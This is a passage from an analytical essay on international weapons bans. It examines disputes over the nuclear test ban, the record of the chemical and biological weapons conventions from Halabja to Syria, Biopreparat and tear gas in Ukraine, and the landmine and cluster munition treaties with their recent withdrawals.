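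But the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five recognised nuclear powers all take this to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. *Subcritical* experiments, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, remain legal, and the United States carries them out regularly. Floyd concedes that the network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero.

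A government can also muffle a larger explosion. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb is packed tightly in rock, which carries the shock outwards. NNSA (2026), the American agency in charge of nuclear warheads, explains that in a *decoupled* test the bomb goes off inside a large chamber, so much less of the shock reaches distant sensors and the explosion looks smaller than it was.

The treaty provides for consultation and, as a last resort, on-site inspections. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were in Namibia rehearsing an inspection. But no real inspection can take place until the treaty takes effect, which requires nine more states to ratify it. Until then, an accusation that a state has set off a small nuclear explosion may be impossible to settle.

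One such accusation is now central to the dispute. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, said that China had secretly carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. The Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) contains his speech. Floyd replied the same day, in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later he added that it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but that they were far below the threshold and the data could not establish their cause.

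American officials are much more confident. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a reading from Kazakhstan showed a magnitude of 2.75 and that there was "very little possibility" of anything but an explosion. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) contrasts his claim with a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found no unusual activity in satellite images of China's old test site, Lop Nur, and no conclusive evidence of an explosion. China called the charge "outright lies". *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted that no other government had confirmed it. Nobody outside the governments concerned can tell from the public evidence whether China tested.

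### From the Senate's refusal to "an equal basis"

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for the United States in 1996. Ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, and in October 1999 only 48 senators voted for it, with 51 against. Opponents argued that other countries could cheat undetected and that American warheads might become unreliable without testing. The vote damaged the treaty, but the United States kept to the testing moratorium it had begun in 1992.

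Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 fits the same description. The Russian government said it wanted the same status as the United States. Russia continued to observe its moratorium, finished the last of the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory that December, and still sends their data to Vienna.

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War (the Pentagon) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of delivery systems. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Pentagon tests missiles, while the Department of Energy is responsible for warheads, and that Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. A few days later President Vladimir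 Putin ordered preparations for possible Russian tests. AP reported that his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first.

In a speech in February, DiNanno said that Trump's order had referred to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' own moratoria. He accused Russia of *supercritical* tests, which set off a growing chain reaction. Both countries deny testing. Yeaw then said that the United States was ready to match such tests at low yields and that Trump would decide when. It has not done so. An underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of decoupled tests abroad. When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release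 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Most of this argument is about how the norm applies. DiNanno accused China of hiding nuclear tests because it knew they violated test-ban commitments, and China's embassy denied this and urged the United States to keep its own promise not to test, Thairath reports. Both sides treat testing as shameful. If DiNanno is right, the norm did not stop China from testing, but it did lead the Chinese army to go to some trouble to conceal the tests.

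Other American statements come closer to disputing the ban's validity. Yeaw called the treaty "basically a fig leaf", since countries can learn from explosions too small for its network to detect. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called resuming tests "very responsible" and said it would probably make nuclear conflict less likely, a justification that would hold even if every other country had stopped testing. The failed American attempt to remove support for the test ban from the 2026 review document also suggests doubts about the ban itself.

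### How much of the restraint is self-interest

The United States has more test data than any other country, so it loses the least if everyone stops testing. Its laboratories can check computer simulations against the records of a thousand explosions and supplement those records with subcritical experiments. Even Vice President JD Vance, while defending Trump's order, said that the arsenal was known to work. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) cites specialists who say that if the United States tested again, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

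Some people doubt that simulation is enough. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues in Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026) that engineers cannot be sure which electronics would survive a nuclear blast, because the models of its effects on them date from a time when transistors were thousands of times larger. Luckey sells military electronics, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. His argument for testing is still more serious than doubts about whether old warheads would explode. But it is a weaker argument for any particular test, because the electromagnetic pulse he worries about comes from an explosion high above the ground, which the 1963 treaty already forbids the United States to carry out.

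The order of events also suggests that states stopped testing out of self-interest. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, so the 1996 treaty cannot have caused the two largest testers to stop. France conducted a final series in 1995 and 1996 despite worldwide protests, and China carried out its last declared test less than two months before it signed the treaty. Both stopped once they had the data they wanted. But if they had expected to ignore the ban later, they would have had little reason to hurry, so the prospect of a treaty seems to have mattered.

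Self-interest explains China's and India's restraint less well. China has tested less than a twentieth as often as the United States and, by DiNanno's account, is on course for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It would probably learn a good deal from new tests. India may need them even more. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped to run the 1998 tests, said publicly that India's hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of its intended yield. The Indian government denied it and has not tested again. Both countries have other reasons to hold back. China would lose more if the United States resumed testing than it would gain from its own tests, and India has its nuclear trade to protect. But India's trade partners would have no reason to punish a test if they thought testing was normal, so part of the penalty India would face comes from the norm.

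The test ban therefore gives some support to a narrower version of Vermeer's claim. Wide agreement that testing is wrong has made the consequences of testing worse for governments, even those that never accepted the treaty. But there has been no clear case since 1996 of a major power badly wanting to test, so this consensus has not been shown to hold back one that does.

### What a first test by a major power would reveal

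Floyd expects a "domino effect" if any large nuclear power resumes testing. Russia has already promised to test if the United States does, so we would learn little about the norm from a Russian test that followed an American one. It would confirm that Russia's restraint was conditional on American restraint, as Russian officials have always said. We would learn just as little if Britain and France held back, since neither has shown much sign of wanting to test.

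The behaviour of India, Pakistan and China would reveal more. If India had a recent precedent to cite and still did not test, something other than the great powers' example must be restraining it. The response of American allies would also matter. They condemned India in 1998, when it had broken no treaty. If they stayed silent about an American test, that would suggest they had objected more to who was testing than to the testing itself. A new North Korean test would be a smaller trial of the same kind, because Russia now describes the North Korean nuclear programme as a "closed issue", according to DiNanno.

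Governments might not agree on which test came first. The United States could carry out a small explosion and present it as a reply to China's in 2020, while Russia and China treated it as the first breach and prepared tests of their own. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to prevent this by adopting voluntary transparency measures at their old test sites. Campaigners proposed such measures in 2005, but some governments called them premature.

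## The bans on chemical and biological weapons

Chemical weapons harm people through the toxic action of a substance such as chlorine, mustard gas or the nerve agent sarin. Biological weapons spread disease with living organisms, mainly bacteria and viruses, or poison people with the toxins that organisms produce. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war. Governments later dealt with the two separately, in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Almost every country has joined both conventions, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. No government today openly argues for either kind of weapon.

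Comparing the two bans therefore helps to separate the effect of agreement from that of inspection, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty combines. If moral agreement were enough, both bans should have worked about equally well. The comparison is imperfect because biological weapons are also harder to find. A few cells can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, in the same kind of tank that a vaccine factory uses.

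### From the Geneva Protocol to Halabja

German troops released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium in April 1915, and both sides used gas for the rest of the First World War. It killed roughly 90,000 soldiers and injured around a million. Under the Geneva Protocol, states promised not to use poisonous gases or "bacteriological methods" against one another in war. They could still make and store these weapons, and many reserved the right to use them if an enemy did so first. The protocol had no inspectors and no procedure for investigating complaints, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

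Governments broke the norm mostly against people who could not retaliate. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had not ratified the protocol, used gas and spread plague in China. The main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but never used it against each other in battle.

Iraq, a party to the protocol, was using mustard gas against Iranian troops by 1983. The next year it became the first country known to have used a nerve agent in battle. Iran complained, and the UN Secretary-General sent experts, who examined patients and munitions and confirmed that both chemicals had been used. The Security Council condemned the attacks in a statement that did not name Iraq. It named Iraq in 1986 but imposed no sanctions. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed several thousand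 civilians. That May the Council passed its first resolution on the gas attacks, telling both sides to refrain from using chemical weapons.

Nobody on the Council argued that Iraq had a right to use gas, and after 1984 there was good evidence that it had done so. The Council responded weakly for political reasons. The United States feared an Iranian victory and was sharing intelligence with Iraq, and after Halabja American officials suggested that Iran might be partly to blame. Wide agreement that gas is wrong did little to protect its victims, because the states able to punish Iraq wanted it to survive the war.

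The attacks did have consequences later. Exporting countries began to coordinate controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons in 1985, forming what became the Australia Group. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris to reaffirm the protocol. Negotiators finished a complete ban on chemical weapons in 1992 after years of talks, although the end of the Cold War probably helped them more than outrage over Halabja did.

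### Price's history of the taboo

High explosives killed far more soldiers in the First World War than gas did, yet no treaty bans them. The political scientist Richard Price asked why in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995). He argues that the cruelty of gas does not fully explain the difference, because people have protested against many new weapons and then grown used to them. He thinks the taboo has its own history, in which accident played a large part.

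At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The promise seemed easy to make because nobody had such shells. But it meant that gas was already forbidden when it was first used on a large scale, and Germany felt obliged to argue that it had kept the agreement because it had released the chlorine from cylinders rather than shells. After the First World War, chemical manufacturers exaggerated the power of gas to persuade governments to protect their industry, which made the public more afraid of it. By 1925 diplomats could treat gas as a separate category of weapon. Price also finds that the taboo drew on ideas about how "civilised" nations fight one another, which made it weaker when a European power attacked people it did not regard as civilised.

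Critics reply that gas was not very useful. The wind can blow it back, masks protect trained troops well, and protective suits slow the attacker's own soldiers. Gas caused only about one per cent of military deaths in the First World War. On this view, the great powers gave up a weapon they hardly wanted. This is also part of Trager's explanation for both conventions.

Price answers that a weapon's usefulness depends on how much armies spend on it and train with it, and armies that considered gas illegitimate did less of both. Fear of retaliation also doesn't explain every case of restraint. Late in the Second World War, American forces could have gassed Japanese garrisons on Pacific islands, and Japan could have done little in return. President Franklin Roosevelt had publicly promised that the United States would not use gas first.

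Price is right that low usefulness alone would not have produced a taboo, since armies normally abandon poor weapons without a treaty. But the record of gas use also supports his critics. Gas works best on people without masks, and its victims since 1925 have mostly been poorly protected troops and civilians, so the norm has been most reliable where there was least to gain from breaking it.

### What the chemical inspectors can do

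The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. It forbids them to develop, produce or store chemical weapons, and it abolished the right to retaliate with them. It covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so the ban applies to newly invented poisons even if the convention does not list them.

Members must declare their stockpiles and weapons factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors then watch them being destroyed. Members must also declare civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern. Inspectors visit some of these plants every year, and the 2027 budget provides for 241 visits.

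A member that suspects another can demand a *challenge inspection*. Wasil and colleagues write that inspectors can set out at 12 hours' notice and that the accused state cannot refuse them. Only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council's 41 elected members can stop the inspection. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may have to open its own sites to inspection in return.

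Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had more than half and the United States had most of the rest. Both missed their deadlines by years, but the last declared stocks were gone by July 2023, which OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) calls a great success. Inspections were only part of the reason. The two governments had agreed to large cuts in 1990, before the convention existed, and their old munitions were dangerous to keep. But inspections helped because they let each government verify that the other was destroying its weapons.

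Verifying that a state has destroyed its declared chemical weapons does not show that it declared all of them. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia's declared stockpile had been destroyed. Less than six months later, two attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent of the Novichok type, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

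### Syria joins the convention and goes on using gas

In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin struck Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that the attack killed more than 1,000 people and that Syria then joined the convention under American and Russian pressure, averting threatened Western military strikes. Syria's membership is therefore poor evidence that President Bashar al-Assad's government accepted the norm.

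At first the great powers worked together. Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW at the time, recalls that more than thirty countries and the European Union paid into a fund for its joint mission with the UN to remove Syria's arsenal. By mid-2014, ships had carried about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of the country during a civil war. A threat of force backed by inspectors achieved this removal.

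Syrian forces were by then dropping chlorine from helicopters. Because chlorine is a common industrial chemical, Syria could legally keep it, though not as a weapon. Sarin attacks followed in 2017. Iraq had broken only the old protocol, but *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on 'Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons'*, from the disarmament website The Trench, stresses that Syria was a party to the new convention. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, has documented 222 chemical attacks in the country (SNHR, 2026).

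Governments soon disagreed about who was responsible. The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria established only whether someone had used a chemical weapon, not who had used it, according to The Jerusalem Post. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN–OPCW body to identify the culprits. The body blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, and in late 2017 Russia vetoed its renewal.

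OPCW members could bypass the veto because the organisation can decide by a two-thirds majority. In June 2018 they voted to let the organisation itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later on cases in which the fact-finding mission had already established that chemical weapons were used or likely used (OPCW 2026).

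Russia called the new power illegitimate and, according to Sputnik's *La OPAQ aprueba presupuesto para 2020*, argued that only the Security Council had the authority to blame a state. It lost a 2019 vote on the team's funding by 106 to 19, as Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje* reported, and later withheld the part of its dues that would have paid for the team. In 2025, the organisation's head was still explaining the 2018 decision to delegations that disagreed about it, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties*.

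The team's first report, in 2020, found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the village of Latamenah in 2017. The Executive Council told Syria what it had to do to comply, but Syria did not do so. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, the first time they had done this to any state. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against, including Russia, China and Iran, and 34 abstentions. Another 57 members did not vote, so fewer than half of all members supported the suspension.

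Governments that agreed on the norm could disagree about the evidence, or about whether a majority should punish a member, so the low vote doesn't mean that the other members tolerated chemical weapons. The United Arab Emirates, for example, called any use of chemical weapons a flagrant violation, but its mission to the UN also defended the OPCW's tradition of deciding by consensus and objected to a later decision on Syria as unprecedented.

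The suspension did not make Assad cooperate, and i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls it largely symbolic. Assad's overthrow in December 2024 changed Syria's behaviour. The new government gave inspectors access to sites, documents and witnesses. It also cooperated with the identification team on a January 2026 report about Kafr Zeita, the first time Syria had done so since the team was founded. According to the EEAS's *Syria* (2026), the report found that a Syrian military helicopter most likely dropped a cylinder of chlorine there in October 2016, injuring 35 people whom the investigators could name.

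In May 2026, inspectors announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Assad's government had never declared. OPCW (2026) reported that it had by then verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's official list. WTOP News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that Assad's government admitted having chemical weapons at 26 locations, while the OPCW suspects about a hundred more sites. Inspectors had rightly doubted the declaration for years, but they could not search the country without its government's help.

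The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. Qatar proposed the decision, and 66 other members co-sponsored it. The council adopted it by consensus, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which Asharq Al-Awsat describes as the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

Unpaid contributions may now delay the remaining work, and they can halt inspections even if none of the late payers disputes the norm. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that members have failed to pay about a quarter of this year's budget and that the OPCW will pause its operational activities. According to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), the United States had paid only a fifth of its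 €17 million share by October, and the pause may cover work in Syria.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. Soldiers under attack cannot easily tell an irritant from something deadlier, and they may retaliate with chemical weapons of their own. Tear gas can also help an army kill enemy soldiers. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use it to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shoot them.

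In 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from Ukraine contained CS, a common tear gas, but did not say who had used it. A Ukrainian report of November 2026 attributes its use in one attack to Russian forces. On 20 September 2024, near Illinka in the Dnipropetrovsk region, a drone dropped a gas grenade on Ukrainian troops. According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, two laboratories designated by the OPCW found CS in the samples, and Ukrainian investigators traced the type of grenade from a Russian state factory through a military arsenal to units at the front. Quell (2026) says in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* that this is the first investigation to connect the gas to the Russian military.

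The laboratories' finding is strong because both belong to the OPCW's own network. Ukraine, which is a party to the war, identified the attacker, although the OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's procedures met its standards. Ukraine also claims more than 14,000 similar cases since 2022, based on its own count. Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Thirty-four countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible.

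Russia has also lost support within the organisation. In 2023 it received 65 votes, one short of what it needed to keep its Executive Council seat. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* reports that it received 51 in 2025 and 46 in November 2026, when Poland got 117 and Estonia 111. Tarabrin blamed an unfair voting formula and bloc discipline. Some countries probably voted against Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, so the decline doesn't measure only support for the chemical weapons ban.

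British diplomats said at the same meeting that the norm was under greater pressure than at any time since countries signed the convention, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. They cited Ukraine, allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan, and the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain is campaigning against Russia, but the OPCW's leadership has also publicly expressed concern about the growing number of allegations worldwide. More allegations do not prove more use, since people can now record suspected attacks with phones and drones and report them to an international organisation. If the reports from Ukraine are right, though, a major power is frequently using a chemical that it has found useful in trench warfare.

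### What a denial concedes

Violators of the chemical weapons ban have seldom defended what they did. Syria's envoy said in 2021 that terrorist groups had staged the attacks, and Russia denied any part in poisoning Navalny, as Estado de Minas' *Opaq pede mais transparência a Síria e Rússia* (2021) reports. Russia also denies using chemical weapons in Ukraine and accuses the Ukrainians of using them. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, these denials help the norm because none of them challenges its validity.

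Russia has denied the tear gas allegations, although it could have started an application dispute instead. The United States has long claimed that its forces may use riot-control agents for certain defensive purposes in war, such as rescuing a downed pilot, and Russia could have argued that its own use was an exception of this kind. It presumably chose denial because it expects few governments to accept the exception.

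Iraq is a partial exception. In 1984 one of its military spokesmen boasted that Iraq had an insecticide for every harmful insect, and in July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted that Iraq had used chemical weapons. He said that Iran had used them first, which was an excuse under the old protocol because it allowed retaliation in kind. By then, hardly anyone had punished Iraq for years. Governments may try less hard to deny a breach when they expect admitting it to do them little harm.

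Assad, by contrast, would have had reason to deny using sarin even if he had no moral objection to it and only wanted to avoid American missiles. His denials show that he expected other governments to react badly, but not that he accepted the ban himself.

Denials can also do damage that the distinction between validity and application disputes does not capture. When Russia endorsed Syria's account, it disputed what had happened, not the ban or its scope. Every government could therefore go on condemning chemical weapons while the Security Council did nothing about Syria's. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* warns that the norm will erode if repeated violations go unchallenged. Disagreement about the facts can let violations go unchallenged even if no one speaks against the norm.

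### The biological ban and the Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers saw little military need for such weapons in a country with a nuclear arsenal, and cheap biological weapons might have helped poorer states to threaten the United States. Diplomats then negotiated a ban on biological weapons before one on chemical weapons because they expected to agree on it quickly. The Soviet Union would not accept intrusive inspections, so the Biological Weapons Convention has none. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it, or complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself.

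The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were its depositaries, the governments that keep the official documents. The Soviet Union was also building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Wasil and colleagues describe Biopreparat, a network of research and production sites that operated from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. These sites produced anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus in huge quantities, some of it for intercontinental missiles.

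Outsiders had one good chance to discover the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but they couldn't visit the city, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist with long experience of the subject, found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, and Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk, which showed that the victims had lived or worked downwind of the plant. By then the defectors Vladimir Pasechnik, who left for Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who reached the United States in 1992, had revealed the whole programme.

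Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no programme. His account is somewhat self-serving, since it makes his work look defensive. But it shows that a lack of inspection also creates problems for states that keep their promises, because the United States had disarmed and could not prove it.

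The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and its members have tried to make up for this. Since 1987 they have exchanged yearly reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease, though in most years fewer than half of them have sent one. From 1991 a group of experts studied ways to verify compliance, and negotiators then drafted a protocol under which states would declare certain sites and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that a cheating state could still hide significant work at sites it did not have to declare. Wasil and colleagues add that the United States feared for its companies' trade secrets, and officials also worried about exposing the country's own defensive research.

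Supporters of the protocol thought that imperfect checks would still make cheating harder. Iraq's experience after the 1991 Gulf War gives them some support. UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals could have needed. In 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons. But Iraq had been defeated, and the inspectors had sweeping powers that no ordinary member of the convention would accept. Something close to the problem Mahley raised also occurred later in Syria, where the weapons survived at undeclared sites. His objection is as much a reason for stronger inspections as for having none.

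Members took up the question again in December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification among its topics. The group decides by consensus, and in December 2024 its members came close to creating two modest bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to encourage cooperation, but could not agree. The group is supposed to finish before the next review conference, which is due by the end of 2027. A verification system would then need a further agreement.

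### Agreement with and without inspectors

The Soviet case counts against the strong version of Vermeer's claim. Soviet diplomats kept affirming the biological ban, and no other government questioned it, while the Soviet Union, a depositary of the convention, prepared to fight with smallpox. The agreement did influence Soviet behaviour, since the government hid Biopreparat behind civilian work and lied about Sverdlovsk, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building the weapons. Secrecy alone would be weak evidence of that influence, because armies also hide legal programmes. The ban may have restrained other countries, but without inspectors it is hard to know how many wanted such weapons and held back because of it.

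Inspection did not stop the Syrian government from cheating either. But it removed most of the declared arsenal from Assad's control, and after the great powers stopped cooperating, it gave the other members laboratory results and witness statements to weigh against his denials. No comparable evidence existed for Sverdlovsk until thirteen years after the leak. The OPCW's voting rule was just as important, because if every decision had needed consensus, Russia could have blocked the identification team and Syria's suspension regardless of the evidence.

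Even so, 87 votes and extensive evidence did not protect Syrians from Assad's air force. Inspectors could narrow the dispute about the facts, but only states with military or economic power could have acted on their findings, and those states were divided over the war itself. The same divisions had protected Iraq in the 1980s, when almost nobody doubted that it had used chemical weapons.

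## The bans on landmines and cluster munitions

An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or touches a tripwire. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bomblets, many of which fail to explode on landing and then act much like mines. Both weapons can kill people decades after a war. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, or Mine Ban Treaty, bans antipersonnel mines, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither, although all three belong to the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

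The founders of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions accepted fewer members in return for stricter rules, so the two treaties help show how much agreement a norm needs, and from whom. Five countries have left openly and lawfully since 2025, which no member of the chemical or biological weapons convention has done.

### A ban written outside the consensus rule

Governments first tried to restrict landmines through negotiations that included all the main military powers. A 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, limited how armies could use mines, and its members met in 1995 and 1996 to make the rules stricter. By then aid workers and human rights groups had formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which wanted a total ban. Some of them had treated mine victims or cleared mines in countries such as Cambodia. But the treaty's members decided by consensus,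 and they did not agree to a ban. The rules they adopted in May 1996 kept mines legal but required armies to use mines that detectors could find, and to fence and mark a minefield unless its mines destroyed themselves.

That October, Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa. On the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft, and other middle powers such as Norway and South Africa helped win support for it. At the final negotiation, in Oslo in September 1997, only governments that had endorsed a total ban could participate fully, and two-thirds of them could adopt a text if they failed to reach consensus. The United States joined late and asked first for an exception for its mines in South Korea, then for a nine-year delay. In a consensus forum it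 could have blocked agreement until the others accepted its terms, but in Oslo they refused, and it did not sign. In Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed the treaty (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

Finnemore and Sikkink use the mine ban as an example of a tipping point. About sixty states, roughly a third of all states, supported a ban in May 1997, and twice as many signed the treaty seven months later. Britain and France both produced mines, so they gave up more than most other signatories. Finnemore and Sikkink think the two countries' decisions may have contributed to the cascade of support.

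Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, though they can ask for more time to clear it. Mines designed to destroy vehicles remain legal. The treaty has no inspectors. Governments report on themselves every year, and campaigners check those reports against evidence from the field in the *Landmine Monitor*. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors either, but a government would find it harder to hide minefields than a germ laboratory, because mines cause wounds that doctors can recognise.

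The same method worked again nine years later. In November 2006 the members of the 1980 treaty could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, and 107 of them adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. According to ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), the new treaty took effect in August 2010 and gives members eight years to destroy their stocks. The United States, supported by Russia and China, then proposed a weaker agreement under the 1980 treaty, covering only munitions made before 1980. About fifty governments rejected it in 2011 because they thought it would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable. They could block it because the 1980 treaty requires consensus, the same rule that had let the military powers prevent a ban. Some governments now want to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the 1980 treaty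 too.

### Production, trade and casualties

More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), summarising the latest *Landmine Monitor*, lists 15 that still make them or keep the option, and only five of these appear to be actively producing or developing them. Together, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Of the treaty's 162 members, 157 report having no stocks. Legal trade in mines almost disappeared, although it was already shrinking when governments signed the treaty. The United States had stopped its exports in 1992.

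Countries outside the treaty changed their conduct too. By the campaigners' count, as many as 15 governments were laying mines around 2000, but only two or three were in most years of the 2010s. The United States hardly used antipersonnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, and Presidents Barack Obama and Joe Biden both adopted policies confining them to the Korean peninsula. Its restraint is some of the best evidence that the norm mattered, because the United States had not agreed to give up mines. The evidence is not conclusive, since American forces were mostly fighting insurgents and moving fast, and mines would have been of little use to them.

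The cluster munitions treaty appears to have an even better record. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any country after it joined. Only ten countries used the weapons in the treaty's first 15 years, and UN News (2025) notes that none of them was a member. But, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may have complied as much because they were already inclined to avoid the weapons as because the treaty restrained them. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) offers better evidence that the stigma extends beyond members. Israel and Cambodia, neither of which has joined, both protested that an enemy had used cluster munitions against them.

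Casualty counts are a poor measure of either treaty's success. The campaigners recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 1999, and about 3,500 in 2013. The total rose above 8,500 in 2016, largely because armed groups were laying home-made mines. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026) reports at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, the third yearly rise in a row. Where the victims' status was known, 84 per cent were civilians.

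Many of these people were hurt by weapons that armies had left behind years before. Syria recorded 1,602 casualties in 2025, up by more than half, which The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) attributes to people going home to contaminated land. Myanmar, where the army and its opponents are still laying mines, had the most casualties, with 1,891. Neither country is a member. Casualties can therefore rise even if every member complies, or fall because a war has ended.

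### Six withdrawals and a suspension

Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, six months after giving notice. The statement of reasons in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024) says that Lithuania signed early in the hope that its neighbours would follow. Russia instead used cluster munitions widely in Ukraine. Lithuania had never owned any, so its withdrawal ended a commitment but did not revive an old practice.

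That same month the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, and Finland soon announced the same plan. Some accounts date all five exits to 2025, when the governments gave notice, but the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, gives the dates they took effect. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), *Latvia* (2025) and *Lithuania* (2025). Finland's exit followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February, according to the United Nations' *Finland* (2025) and *Poland* (2025). These were the treaty's first withdrawals.

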